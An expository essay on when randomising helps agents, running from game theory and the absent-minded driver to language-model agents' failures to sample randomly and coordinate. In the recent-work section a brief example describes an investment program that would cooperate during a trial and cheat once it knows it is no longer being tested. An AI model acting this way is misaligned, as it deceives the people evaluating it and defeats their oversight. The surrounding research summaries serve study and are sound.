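A forecaster can be in the kicker's position too. Suppose one expert always says yes, another always says no, and the forecaster must choose which to follow in each of *T* rounds. If the forecaster's policy is deterministic, an adversary who knows it can predict each forecast and make the opposite answer true, so the forecaster is wrong all *T* times. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better expert makes at most *T*/2 mistakes. If the forecaster instead tosses a fair coin that the adversary can't foresee, the forecaster also makes *T*/2 mistakes on average.

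An adversary can make the weighted majority algorithm wrong in every round. The algorithm follows the side with more total weight and halves the weight of experts who were wrong. Suppose it breaks ties by saying yes. In the first round the weights are equal, so it says yes, and the adversary makes the answer no. The first expert's weight is now half the second's, so in the next round the algorithm says no, and the adversary makes the answer yes. The weights are then equal again and the cycle repeats. Given the same answers, the randomised version is wrong with probability 1/2 in the first round and 2/3 in the second, or 58 per cent of the time on average.

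The two experts who always disagree show that no deterministic forecaster can guarantee fewer than twice the best expert's mistakes. Randomising can guarantee about 1.39 times, so it has a real advantage against this kind of adversary. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky objects that 1.39 and the deterministic version's 2.41 are only upper bounds, and that someone might find a better deterministic bound tomorrow. One commenter claimed that the same bound held for both versions, under weak assumptions about the experts. The example shows that a better proof could reduce 2.41 to 2, but not to 1.39.

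On ordinary data, randomising gives worse results. If 70 per cent of the cards in a shuffled pack are blue, always guessing blue is right 70 per cent of the time, while guessing blue with probability 0.7 is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Another commenter simulated both algorithms with experts who made independent errors. The randomised one did worse, as Yudkowsky had predicted, and both did far better than their bounds.

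The dispute was therefore about when to plan for an adversary. Aaronson accepted the convexity argument but not Yudkowsky's conclusion. He gave the example of searching a string of *n* bits, a quarter of them ones, to find out whether the ones are all in the left half or all in the right. With 1,000 bits and any deterministic order of checking, some string has zeros in the first 250 places checked, so the search can take 251 looks. A random search takes about four looks on average to find a one, whatever the string.

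Yudkowsky suggested that instead of "the worst case", computer scientists should speak of an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything in your mind except the random bits. Aaronson accepted the description but defended worst-case analysis because programmers don't know which inputs they will get, a reason Steinhardt also gave later. A later commenter added that bad inputs can occur without malice. Simple programs tend to have simple worst cases, and simple inputs are common. For instance, one basic sorting method is slowest on lists already in order.

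Yudkowsky's phrase accurately describes what the proofs assume, but it makes the situation sound rarer than it is. A goalkeeper doesn't need to be superintelligent to exploit a kicker who follows a fixed rule. Keeping notes on the kicker's past penalties can be enough.

### Death in Damascus

Goalkeepers learn a kicker's policy from past penalties. Philosophers have also considered predictors who can foresee a one-time choice. In *Death in Damascus*, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and written it in an appointment book, and his predictions are almost never wrong. The man can stay or travel to Aleppo. Deciding on Aleppo is strong evidence that Death will be there, so the man should stay. But deciding to stay is strong evidence that Death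 will be in Damascus.

Now give the man a coin that Death can't foresee. If he goes to Aleppo with probability *q*, Death's best plan is to wait in the likelier city, and the man survives with probability

*V*(*q*) = min(*q*, 1 − *q*).

This is zero for both fixed choices and 1/2 for a fair coin, so the measure of value is again not convex. Unlike in the penalty case, nothing the man does now can change what Death has written, and his choice is only evidence of it. Icard distinguishes this evidential dependence from causal dependence.

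Philosophers disagree about whether evidential dependence should affect a choice. According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should judge an action only by what it would cause. A man who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city then calculates a 50 per cent chance of survival whether he stays, leaves or tosses the coin, so he should not pay even a small sum for the coin. Yet men who buy it survive half the time, while men who don't almost always die. Arif Ahmed takes this as an argument against the theory. Harper, who defends causal decision theory, also thinks randomising can be rational here.

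### Whether pseudo-random numbers are enough

The kicker, the forecaster and the man in Damascus all need a choice that their opponent can't predict, but it doesn't have to be truly random, as a commenter on *The Power of Noise* points out. Icard mentions choosing by whether the second hand of a clock shows an odd or even number, which would be good enough against many opponents. A footballer has no time to look at a clock during the run-up. Neurons fire in patterns that look random, but whether people can use this to make unpredictable choices is an open question.

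Yudkowsky claims that against an opponent who knows exactly how you choose, the moves 1, 2, 1, 3 are good if they come from quantum noise and bad if they come from any deterministic algorithm. This is true if the opponent knows the seed, but if the seed is secret, it depends on how hard the seed is to find. Suppose a player uses a generator with a 32-bit seed to choose left or right with equal probability on each move, and the opponent knows the program. The opponent can try all 4.3 billion seeds and discard those that don't fit the moves so far. Each move eliminates about half of them, so after about 32 moves usually only one or two remain, and the opponent can soon predict every later move.

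A longer seed is not always enough. The Mersenne Twister, which scientists commonly use for simulations, passes most statistical tests of randomness, but anyone who sees 624 of its full outputs in a row can calculate all the rest. Commenters on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* therefore recommend using a cryptographic generator against an adversary. Such a generator is designed so that nobody without the seed can predict the next number in a practical amount of time. Icard notes that whether such generators exist depends on unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

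Ethernet stations need much less. They could even publish their seeds, as long as the seeds differed, because neither station is trying to match the other's wait. For the man in Damascus, even a good generator may be useless if he runs it in his head, because if Death predicts people by simulating them, the simulation will include the seed.

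## Agents that cannot remember what they did

Penalty takers randomise because a goalkeeper may anticipate them, and Ethernet stations do so because another station follows the same rule. An agent that is alone can also gain from randomising if it has too little memory to tell one occasion from another.

### A robot that does not know where it is

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum robot that cleans two squares, A on the left and B on the right. It can suck up dirt, move left or move right, but it stays where it is if it tries to go beyond the two squares. Suppose its only sensor detects dirt, and it responds only to the sensor's current reading.

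The robot should clean the square it is on if that square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square, but it doesn't know which way that is. If it always goes left, it gets from B to A, but it pushes against the wall for ever if it starts on A. If it always goes right, it gets stuck in the same way when it starts on B. A robot that chooses its direction by tossing a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of going the correct way on each toss, so it reaches the other square in two steps on average.

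Moving at random works less well in larger spaces. One exercise for *Intelligent Agents* is to find an environment in which a randomised robot does badly, and a long corridor is one. A robot that moves left or right at random along a row of *n* squares takes an average of *n*(*n* − 1) steps to get from one end to the other. The average is 2 steps for two squares, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. A robot that could feel the walls and remember its direction would cross the hundred squares in about 100 steps.

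### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit off the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

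If his rule is to exit he gets 0, and if it is to continue he gets 1. No deterministic rule he can follow takes him home, because that requires continuing at one exit and leaving at the other. Suppose instead that he continues with probability *p* at each exit, with a new draw each time. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

*V*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

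The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. He then gets home on two trips in nine, reaches the motel on four and ends up in the disastrous area on three. Any *p* between 1/3 and 1 is better than always continuing, so the odds don't have to be exact.

The driver's two decisions resemble those of two colliding stations because the information and the rule are the same for both, yet success requires different actions. But the driver makes his decisions one after the other, while the stations act at the same time, so he could solve his problem by remembering whether he had already made the first decision.

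### Why Kuhn's theorem fails

According to Kuhn's theorem, an agent with a perfect memory could make all its draws in advance. If the driver does this by tossing a biased coin in the bar and following the result at every exit, he either always exits or always continues, so he never gets home and the plan is worth at most 1. If he draws again at each exit, he can get home, which no mixture of his deterministic policies allows.

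The theorem also failed for the station that forgot its first wait, but that failure gave the station no reason to randomise, because choosing among schedules at random still can't do better than using the best of them.

A table that prescribes "continue" after one exit and "leave" after two is worth 4, far more than the coin. The driver can't follow it, because by the second exit he has forgotten the part of his percept history that he needs to pick the right row. The convexity argument therefore fails here because it assumes that the agent can carry out any deterministic policy.

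Game theorists call a group of decision points that an agent can't tell apart an *information set*. Piccione and Rubinstein call an agent *absent-minded* if it can pass through the same information set twice in one run. They repeat John Isbell's 1957 proof that a lone agent can do strictly better by randomising only if it is absent-minded, so other kinds of forgetting don't make randomising useful to it.

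Take one information set and hold the agent's behaviour elsewhere fixed. If no run passes through the set more than once, the expected payoff has the form

Σ*ₐ* *b*(*a*)γ*ₐ* + γ,

where *b*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in that set and the γs are constants. The agent loses nothing by giving probability 1 to the action with the largest γ*ₐ*, and it can do the same for every other information set in turn. If a run can pass through the set twice, the payoff may contain products such as *p*(1 − *p*), which are highest somewhere in between.

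An agent that knows how many actions it has taken can't be absent-minded, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out. A clock could therefore replace memory in these cases. The robot could go left at odd-numbered steps and right at even-numbered ones, and the driver could look at the odometer.

### Thirty-five stop signs

Icard extends the example of the driver at a stop sign to a route with 35 signs. Skipping a sign still costs 2 on average in fines, but wear on the car now compounds, so that stopping *K* times costs 1.1ᴷ in all. The expected cost of stopping at *K* signs is therefore

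1.1ᴷ + 2(35 − *K*).

The cost is lowest when the driver stops at 32 signs and skips any three. A driver who forgets every sign can't follow that plan, but can skip each sign with some probability *q*. Each sign then multiplies the wear by 1.1 − 0.1*q* on average, and the expected cost is (1.1 − 0.1*q*)³⁵ + 70*q*.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stop | 71.0 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
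| Skip three signs, stop at 32 | 27.1 |

Tossing the coin gives the forgetful driver about 70 per cent of the saving that memory would bring. Two bits of memory would be enough, because the driver only has to count to three to skip the first three signs. With one bit, the best deterministic plan is to skip the first sign and stop at all the others, which costs 27.5, slightly more than tossing the coin with no memory.

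### Two coins and two memory states

In the early 1970s Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover studied machines that must draw conclusions from more data than they can store. In Icard's example of their results, a machine is shown flips of a coin that lands heads either 99 or 90 per cent of the time, and the two biases are equally likely beforehand. The machine has two memory states, one for each guess about the coin's bias.

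The best deterministic machine starts by guessing 99 per cent, changes its guess at the first tails and never changes back. After *n* flips it is right with probability

½ × 0.99ⁿ + ½ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This rises to 85 per cent after 25 flips and then falls, because even the 99 per cent coin eventually lands tails.

The randomised machine differs only in that, when its guess is 90 per cent and the coin lands heads, it returns to the other guess with a probability of about 1/30.

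| Flips seen | 25 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic machine right | 85% | 68% | 57% | 50% |
| Randomised machine right | 80% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The small probability works as a timer. The 99 per cent coin lands tails about once in 100 flips, so the machine holds the right guess for about 100 flips at a time. It holds the wrong one for about 30. With the 90 per cent coin, it holds the right guess for about 33 flips at a time and the wrong one for about 10. With either coin, the machine is right about 77 per cent of the time.

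A deterministic machine with more states could count instead. For example, it could guess 99 per cent only when the last *k* flips were all heads, which takes *k* + 1 states. With 11 states such a machine is right 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the two-state randomised machine. With 26 states it stays at 85 per cent, as would a two-state machine with a clock if it stopped changing its guess after 25 flips.

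### What it costs to do without chance

Russell and Norvig call randomisation "a useful trick" for simple agents, but add that in most cases a more sophisticated deterministic agent does much better. They propose giving the agent *internal state*, a record of what it can't currently perceive. The four examples support their view, and keeping the record takes few resources.

| Case | Random rule | Deterministic, same memory | Deterministic, more memory | Extra memory |
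|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: average steps to the other square | 2 | Never arrives from one of the squares | 1.5 | 1 bit |
| Absent-minded driver: payoff | 1.33 | 1 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 35 stop signs: cost | 27.4 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 2 bits |
| Two coins: right in the long run | 77% | 50% | 85% | 4 bits |

Icard replies that every real agent receives far more data than it can store, so extra memory raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Hellman and Cover's result also holds for machines of any finite size. This is a good argument that chance can help even a very capable agent, but it doesn't show that the help is usually large. In every case in the table, a few bits of memory help more than the coin does.

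Another of Icard's examples seems to depend on a different premise. A restaurant owner wants to know how many different people came in during the year, but can't keep a list. The owner can use a random hash function to turn each customer's name into a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. With 999 different customers, the smallest number averages 1/1,000, however often each of them returns, so its size gives a rough estimate of the total. No deterministic method with so little memory comes close for *every* possible sequence of customers. But the owner picks the hash function at random only once, so if the owner could assign probabilities to the sequences, some fixed function would do at least as well on average.

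Generating randomness can also require memory. A pseudo-random generator stores a number that changes at each draw, so a driver who carries one effectively has a counter. He could choose a seed whose first number means "continue" and whose second means "leave", and get home every time. The case for randomising is therefore strongest when the randomness comes from outside the agent, or when the agent can't trust its memory.

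Encryption software can lose its record of which numbers it has used. Many encryption schemes need a different number for each message. A counter provides one, but if somebody restores the computer from an old copy, the counter returns to an earlier value and repeats numbers. Drawing a random 96-bit number from fresh noise needs no memory, and the chance of any repeat in four billion messages is about one in nine billion.

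Animals may also switch to random behaviour when a deterministic policy demands too much memory. Icard describes a 1993 experiment by Armando Machado in which pigeons pressed a left or right key and got more food the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. For single presses the best deterministic policy is to alternate, and for pairs it is to repeat left, left, right, right. The pigeons learned both. For triples the best deterministic policy is a cycle of eight presses, which none of them learned. Almost all ended up pressing in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses. This fits the memory explanation, though Icard acknowledges that the eight-press cycle is also hard to discover.

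### What the driver should believe at an exit

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the driver because his plan seems to go wrong as soon as he carries it out. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving is then worth 2 on average, more than the motel is worth, so he now wants to leave. But if he always leaves at exits, he must be at the first one, and he should continue.

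Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. If he continues with probability 2/3, then in 100 trips he sees the first exit 100 times and the second about 67 times. At any exit, he should therefore be 60 per cent confident that it is the first. If he can now choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, he will maximise

0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. But changing *p* also changes how often he sees the second exit, and so what he should believe. The only value that he would not want to revise is *p* = 4/9, which is worth just 1.19 per trip.

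In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. They hold that a driver at one exit can choose only what to do there. If he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

Gilboa reaches the same policy in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* by treating the driver at the two exits as two agents. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, object that this game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because each agent is equally likely to come first, but the real driver cannot assign those roles.

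The 60 per cent belief is still useful for betting. *The Forgetful Passenger*, also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, considers a passenger who is as forgetful as the driver. Suppose the driver continues with probability 1/2, and at each exit the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start the chance of winning is 1/4, so a single ticket is worth $25. At an exit the passenger should put the chance at 1/3, which makes a ticket worth $33. A passenger who buys at every exit gains $5 per trip on average, because they always hold two tickets on the winning trips.

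A third value for *p* comes from averaging the driver's expected payoff over all the exits he sees. This average, (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), is highest at about *p* = 0.53. Commenters on an online post by Wei Dai, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, derived this figure and explained that it is wrong to use it because the average counts a trip past both exits twice, although the driver gets only one payoff for it. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless defend 0.53. They argue that a driver who reaches an exit learns that he has not already left the highway, and that any other value would expose him to a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

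| Probability of continuing | What the driver maximises | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | The value of the plan made in the bar | 1.33 |
| 0.53 | The average payoff over exits seen | 1.28 |
| 4/9 | The payoff from here on, revising both exits | 1.19 |

Dai advises the driver to remember or recompute the plan made at the start and carry it out, without asking which exit this is. That seems right for a driver whose payoff comes once per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein also thought the driver should keep to the plan, but they did not consider the paradox resolved.

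### Recent work on games with imperfect recall

Game theorists say an agent has *imperfect recall* if it loses information it once had. They long left such agents out of the theory, partly because nobody can predict what a person will forget. But designers can decide exactly what a program forgets, and recent papers give reasons for making it forget. A medical program might have to delete patients' records, and a test of an AI system in a simulation may work only if the system can't remember earlier tests. According to *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the absent-minded driver problem is directly relevant to AI agents whose memory is erased.

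Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the value of memory as the ratio of a player's best payoff with perfect recall to the best payoff without it. For the absent-minded driver the ratio is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3, but across games it has no upper limit. Suppose home is at the seventeenth exit and nothing else has any value. A forgetful driver does best by leaving at each exit with probability 1/17, and gets home with probability (1/17)(16/17)¹⁶, or 2.2 per cent. This is also the probability that one particular station wins a slot against sixteen others when each transmits with probability 1/17. A driver who could count the exits would always get home, so the ratio is about 45.

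Berker and colleagues prove that when a lone agent plays as well as it can, any loss from forgetting comes from absent-mindedness or from random events in the environment. With other players, a better memory can do harm. In their example, Alice can try out an investment program, Bobble, before trusting it with her money. If Bobble can't tell the trial from the real investment, it cooperates in both, because if it cheats it may be caught in the trial. Alice can therefore trust it. If Bobble can remember the trial, it will cooperate during the trial and take the money afterwards, so Alice refuses to deal with it and both end up worse off.

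Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines the *degree* of absent-mindedness as the largest number of times that one run can pass through the same information set. The degree is two for the driver with two exits and 35 for the driver with the stop signs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) that choosing a policy means maximising a polynomial, in which absent-mindedness produces the higher powers. In one example, a driver with three exits gets 10 for leaving at the third and 1 for passing all of them. The value of continuing with probability *p* is 10*p*² − 9*p*³, which peaks at 1.83 when *p* = 20/27, while the best deterministic policy is worth 1.

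Any polynomial can arise in this way, so the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note that the problem is NP-hard even for agents that forget without being absent-minded. However, they found a new class of these problems that a computer can solve quickly by reordering the agent's actions. Berker and colleagues show that deciding which memories to restore is also NP-hard when an agent can have only some of them back.

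Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems and found that a leading commercial solver, which searches for the best policy overall, failed on all but tiny ones. They then settled for policies that no small adjustment would improve. *Regret matching*, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better so far, found these fastest. It was often orders of magnitude faster than standard methods that follow the slope of the payoff, and its policies were at least as good.

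## Language-model agents that need to act at random

Developers now routinely run several copies of one language model on the same job. Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *CoAgent*, mention agents that work in parallel on the same code, servers or document. If two copies have the same instructions and see the same list of open tasks, they are in much the same position as two Ethernet stations whose transmissions have just collided. They should pick different tasks, but neither knows which one the other will pick. They may edit the same file, or do the same task twice in different files, as *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes. Agents that clash can lose minutes of work, whereas an Ethernet collision wastes about 50 microseconds.

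### Where the randomness comes from

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z* for how well it would continue the text so far, and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A separate routine, the *sampler*, draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model starts on the next. In principle the model always produces the same scores for the same text, so all the randomness comes from the sampler. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) describe a model's output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and a random seed. The output of an Ethernet station with a pseudo-random generator can also be described as a function of its inputs and a seed.

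The temperature, *T*, controls how much the sampler's random draws affect which token it chooses. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3 when *T* is 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "left" rises to 0.84, and at 0.25 it rises to 0.97. At zero the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the agent has a deterministic policy, and two copies with the same prompt always make the same choices, like two stations with the same fixed rule.

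A higher temperature helps only if the probabilities aren't already extreme. An agent may intend to go left 70 per cent of the time, and even state this, but nothing makes the probability of the token "left" equal 0.7. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined the scores that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to tokens when asked to make such choices. In some cases the top token's score was more than 14 higher than the next, giving odds of over a million to one. Turning those odds into 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

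Copies of a language model normally make independent draws, but from lopsided odds. If each of two copies says "heads" 85 per cent of the time, they match on 74.5 per cent of tosses, instead of the 50 per cent they would match on with even odds. Ethernet cards have nearly the reverse problem, because their rule has the right odds but engineers have to make sure that the draws are independent.

### Coin flips and stated odds

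GPT-4o said "heads" in 85 per cent of the 200 coin tosses that Jang and colleagues requested at a temperature of 1. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97 per cent of calls. When they told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time, and when they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. It had evidently processed the instruction, and it could describe the requested distribution correctly in a single reply. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reported the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it.

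Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues compared published versions of OLMo-2 from successive stages of its training. They measured the share of probability that would have to move to make the answers match the target. It was 0.24 before instruction training and rose at each of three later stages, reaching 0.44. Extra training on ordinary computer code had no such effect on another model, Qwen2.5. Instruction training plausibly has this effect because it mostly rewards the single best answer.

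These models are older, but Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found much the same in six current models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three whose weights are public. Foster told each model to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, using nine values from 1 to 99 per cent. When the models reasoned before answering, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter when the odds were unequal, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning made two of the public models more deterministic, perhaps because a model's reasoning tends to reach the same conclusion even when its wording varies. The six models are not their makers' strongest, and there seems to be no comparable test of those.

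Showing the models their own earlier choices didn't make them random either. At even odds, five of the six then chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. This is a more extreme form of the tennis players' mistake. All 48 of Gemma 4's runs of ten choices contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce that split in only about 12 of the 48. Two copies that alternate like this would keep colliding if they started on the same letter.

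Misaki and Akiba got far better results in 2025 by having the model write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. Typically the model added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after division. Each extra character reduces the bias in the result. If each code independently has a 70 per cent chance of being odd, the chance that the sum of ten codes is odd is within 0.01 percentage points of 50 per cent. For a 30/70 choice, the method brought the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about as close to the target as a pseudo-random generator. It also cut the error of GPT-4o, which had previously picked the likelier option every time, by 92 per cent.

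Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o follow a sampling procedure step by step, but this barely helped because the procedure required the model to think of one random number, and it again picked the numbers it favours. The long string in Misaki and Akiba's method spreads the randomness over many draws. It still relies on the sampler, so at a temperature of zero, two copies with the same prompt would write the same string. Their main tests used five models from 2024 and 2025, and the method still needs to be tested on current ones.

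### Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies

An agent that favours some moves over others does worse against an opponent who looks for patterns. Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten programs designed to exploit habits. The programs could see all the earlier moves, but the model couldn't. The model lost consistently when it could choose freely, and lost by less when told to choose at random. When it used the random string, it roughly broke even, which is what the equilibrium policy guarantees.

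*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models in 500 ten-round games against an opponent that could exploit the model's own probabilities. Instruction-trained models became more predictable in some rounds, especially after a win or a tie, than base models did in any round. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested the decision to randomise separately from the ability to do it. Weaker models played deterministically whatever the prompt, while stronger ones moved towards random play, especially when told that it was the equilibrium.

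In Foster's game, the most recent test, one player, Row, wins more when the two choices match, and the other, Column, wins more when they differ. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on one action, "Top", to as much as four times the prize for matching on the other. Each player's equilibrium odds depend on the other's prizes, so only Column's odds should change, and Row should still choose Top half the time. At the highest prize, the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, and people in an earlier experiment had chosen it 96 per cent of the time.

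Many of the replies worked out the equilibrium correctly, but in a sample that Foster read, some models calculated the right odds and then argued for one action. One wrote, "But since I have to pick one", and picked Top. As with a single penalty kick, this isn't an error against an opponent who plays the equilibrium odds. But copies with the same prompt tend to pick the same action, with no daily changes in form to hide the pattern, so an opponent who has studied one copy can use what it learned against the rest.

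When the two prizes were equal, so that Row had no reason to prefer either action, the models nearly always chose the action listed first in the prompt. Gemma 4 did this in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Two copies of a model that read the same task list are likely to both choose the first task.

### Several copies acting at once

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this in *DPBench* with the dining philosophers puzzle. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five take the fork on their left at the same moment and hold on to it, they are in deadlock and nobody ever eats. At each step the agents choose simultaneously, without talking, whether to take a fork, put down what they hold or wait.

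| All five agents run on | Games ending in deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 |
| Random actions | 13% | 0.30 |

Agents that acted at random had the fewest deadlocks, although with 20 or 30 games per row, their lead over GPT-5.2 could be luck. Three of the models still served more meals than the random agents, so the deadlock rate alone is a poor guide to performance. A follow-up paper, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), reports that agents running Mistral-Small 24B earned a high average score, largely for avoiding deadlock, but never served a meal. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

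In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task and a newer model, Qwen3.5. Two agents have ten steps to collect eight objects, and an agent gets an object only if the other doesn't choose it in the same step. When the agents had identical descriptions, they succeeded in 0.7 per cent of trials at temperature 0 and 11.3 per cent at temperature 1.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness can never replace a real difference between the agents. They prove that two agents drawing from the same probabilities collide at least one time in eight when eight objects are left, and have at most a 27 per cent chance of finishing without a collision. But ten steps leave room for six collisions, so two agents that each picked evenly among the remaining objects would finish in time in about 98 per cent of trials. Most of the failures at a temperature of 1 therefore come from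 the model's uneven probabilities, and choosing with a fair die would have prevented them.

Larger groups show the same herding. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), eleven agents repeatedly chose between two sides. Each agent on the less crowded side gained a point, and each of the others lost one. Agents tossing fair coins would lose about 0.25 points each per round. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.26, and eleven copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40 because they tended to move together. This was a small pilot, with at most three runs of each set-up. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also found that language-model agents sharing a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

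In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. They told thirteen models that each was playing against copies of itself. Games that reward players for differing were the hardest, and several small models came close to the worst possible result. But Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every type of game. Two copies with identical prompts could not beat it in games that reward only differing, so the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" probably gave them roles. The study also scored the probabilities that the models reported, not actions drawn from them, and Foster's results suggest that the two can differ greatly.

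### Random numbers from outside

The most direct remedy is a tool that returns a random number when the model calls it. Foster offered such a tool in both tasks.

| Model | Average error on stated odds, no tool | With tool | Used the tool in the unequal game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 | Nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (highest prize) |
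| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

With the tool, the errors on stated odds were about as small as perfect randomising would produce in samples of this size. In the game, however, some models seldom used it, and an opponent could still gain 4 to 14 per cent against four of the six. A random number is also not enough if the model has no rule for using it. Chong and colleagues put a private random number in every agent's prompt and told the agent it could use or ignore it. The obvious rule is to choose side A for numbers below one half, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices matched this rule only 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

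When the right odds are known, it seems safer for the software that runs the agents to make the random draw and give them only the result, as a network card does with its backoff. That software can also add a random delay (jitter) when an agent retries an overloaded service, without involving the model. No one seems to have tested current models by giving several copies a random-number tool and a clear rule, then making them act at once.

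### Roles, messages and schedulers

A small fixed difference between the agents works very well. When Yuan and colleagues called their two agents A0 and A1, success at a temperature of zero rose from 0.7 to 92.7 per cent, and with the names "Leader" and "Follower" it reached 100 per cent. The names needed a prompt that told the agents to work out a division of labour. With a plainer prompt, agents with the same two names succeeded in only 41 per cent of trials. Showing one of those agents the list in reverse order raised this to 95 per cent, because each agent tended to start at the top of its own list. For objects that both agents had to choose together, however, reversing one agent's list cut success from 97 per cent to zero.

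Hasan and BusiReddyGari compared several remedies in the dining puzzle, though only on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each step | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to vary the timing of grabs | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even seats grab right first, odd seats left | 0% | 0.73 |

The seat rule served the most meals, but it requires numbered seats. The timing instruction is the closest to Ethernet's backoff, but it is hard to judge because *DPBench* describes it both as random waiting by everyone and as a rule that leaves one agent with fewer meals. Each successful remedy was tested in 20 games, so a true deadlock rate of up to 16 per cent could still produce no deadlocks.

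One round of messages fails because all the agents announce their plans at the same moment, so they are still in step when they have to act. Further rounds let them respond to any differences that have appeared, but require four to five times as many calls to the model. A single round can be enough if the messages contain random numbers. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) had identical agents broadcast one random number each and rank themselves by it. Two agents that had to choose different actions then succeeded every time, while deterministic agents succeeded about half the time. These agents were small networks that had learned by trial and error, so the result may not carry over to language models.

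A central scheduler can let the agents act in turn, so that each sees what the last one did. In the dining puzzle, this removed every deadlock for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 per cent of games, mainly because the agents kept waiting, and Grok 4.1 failed in 25 per cent.

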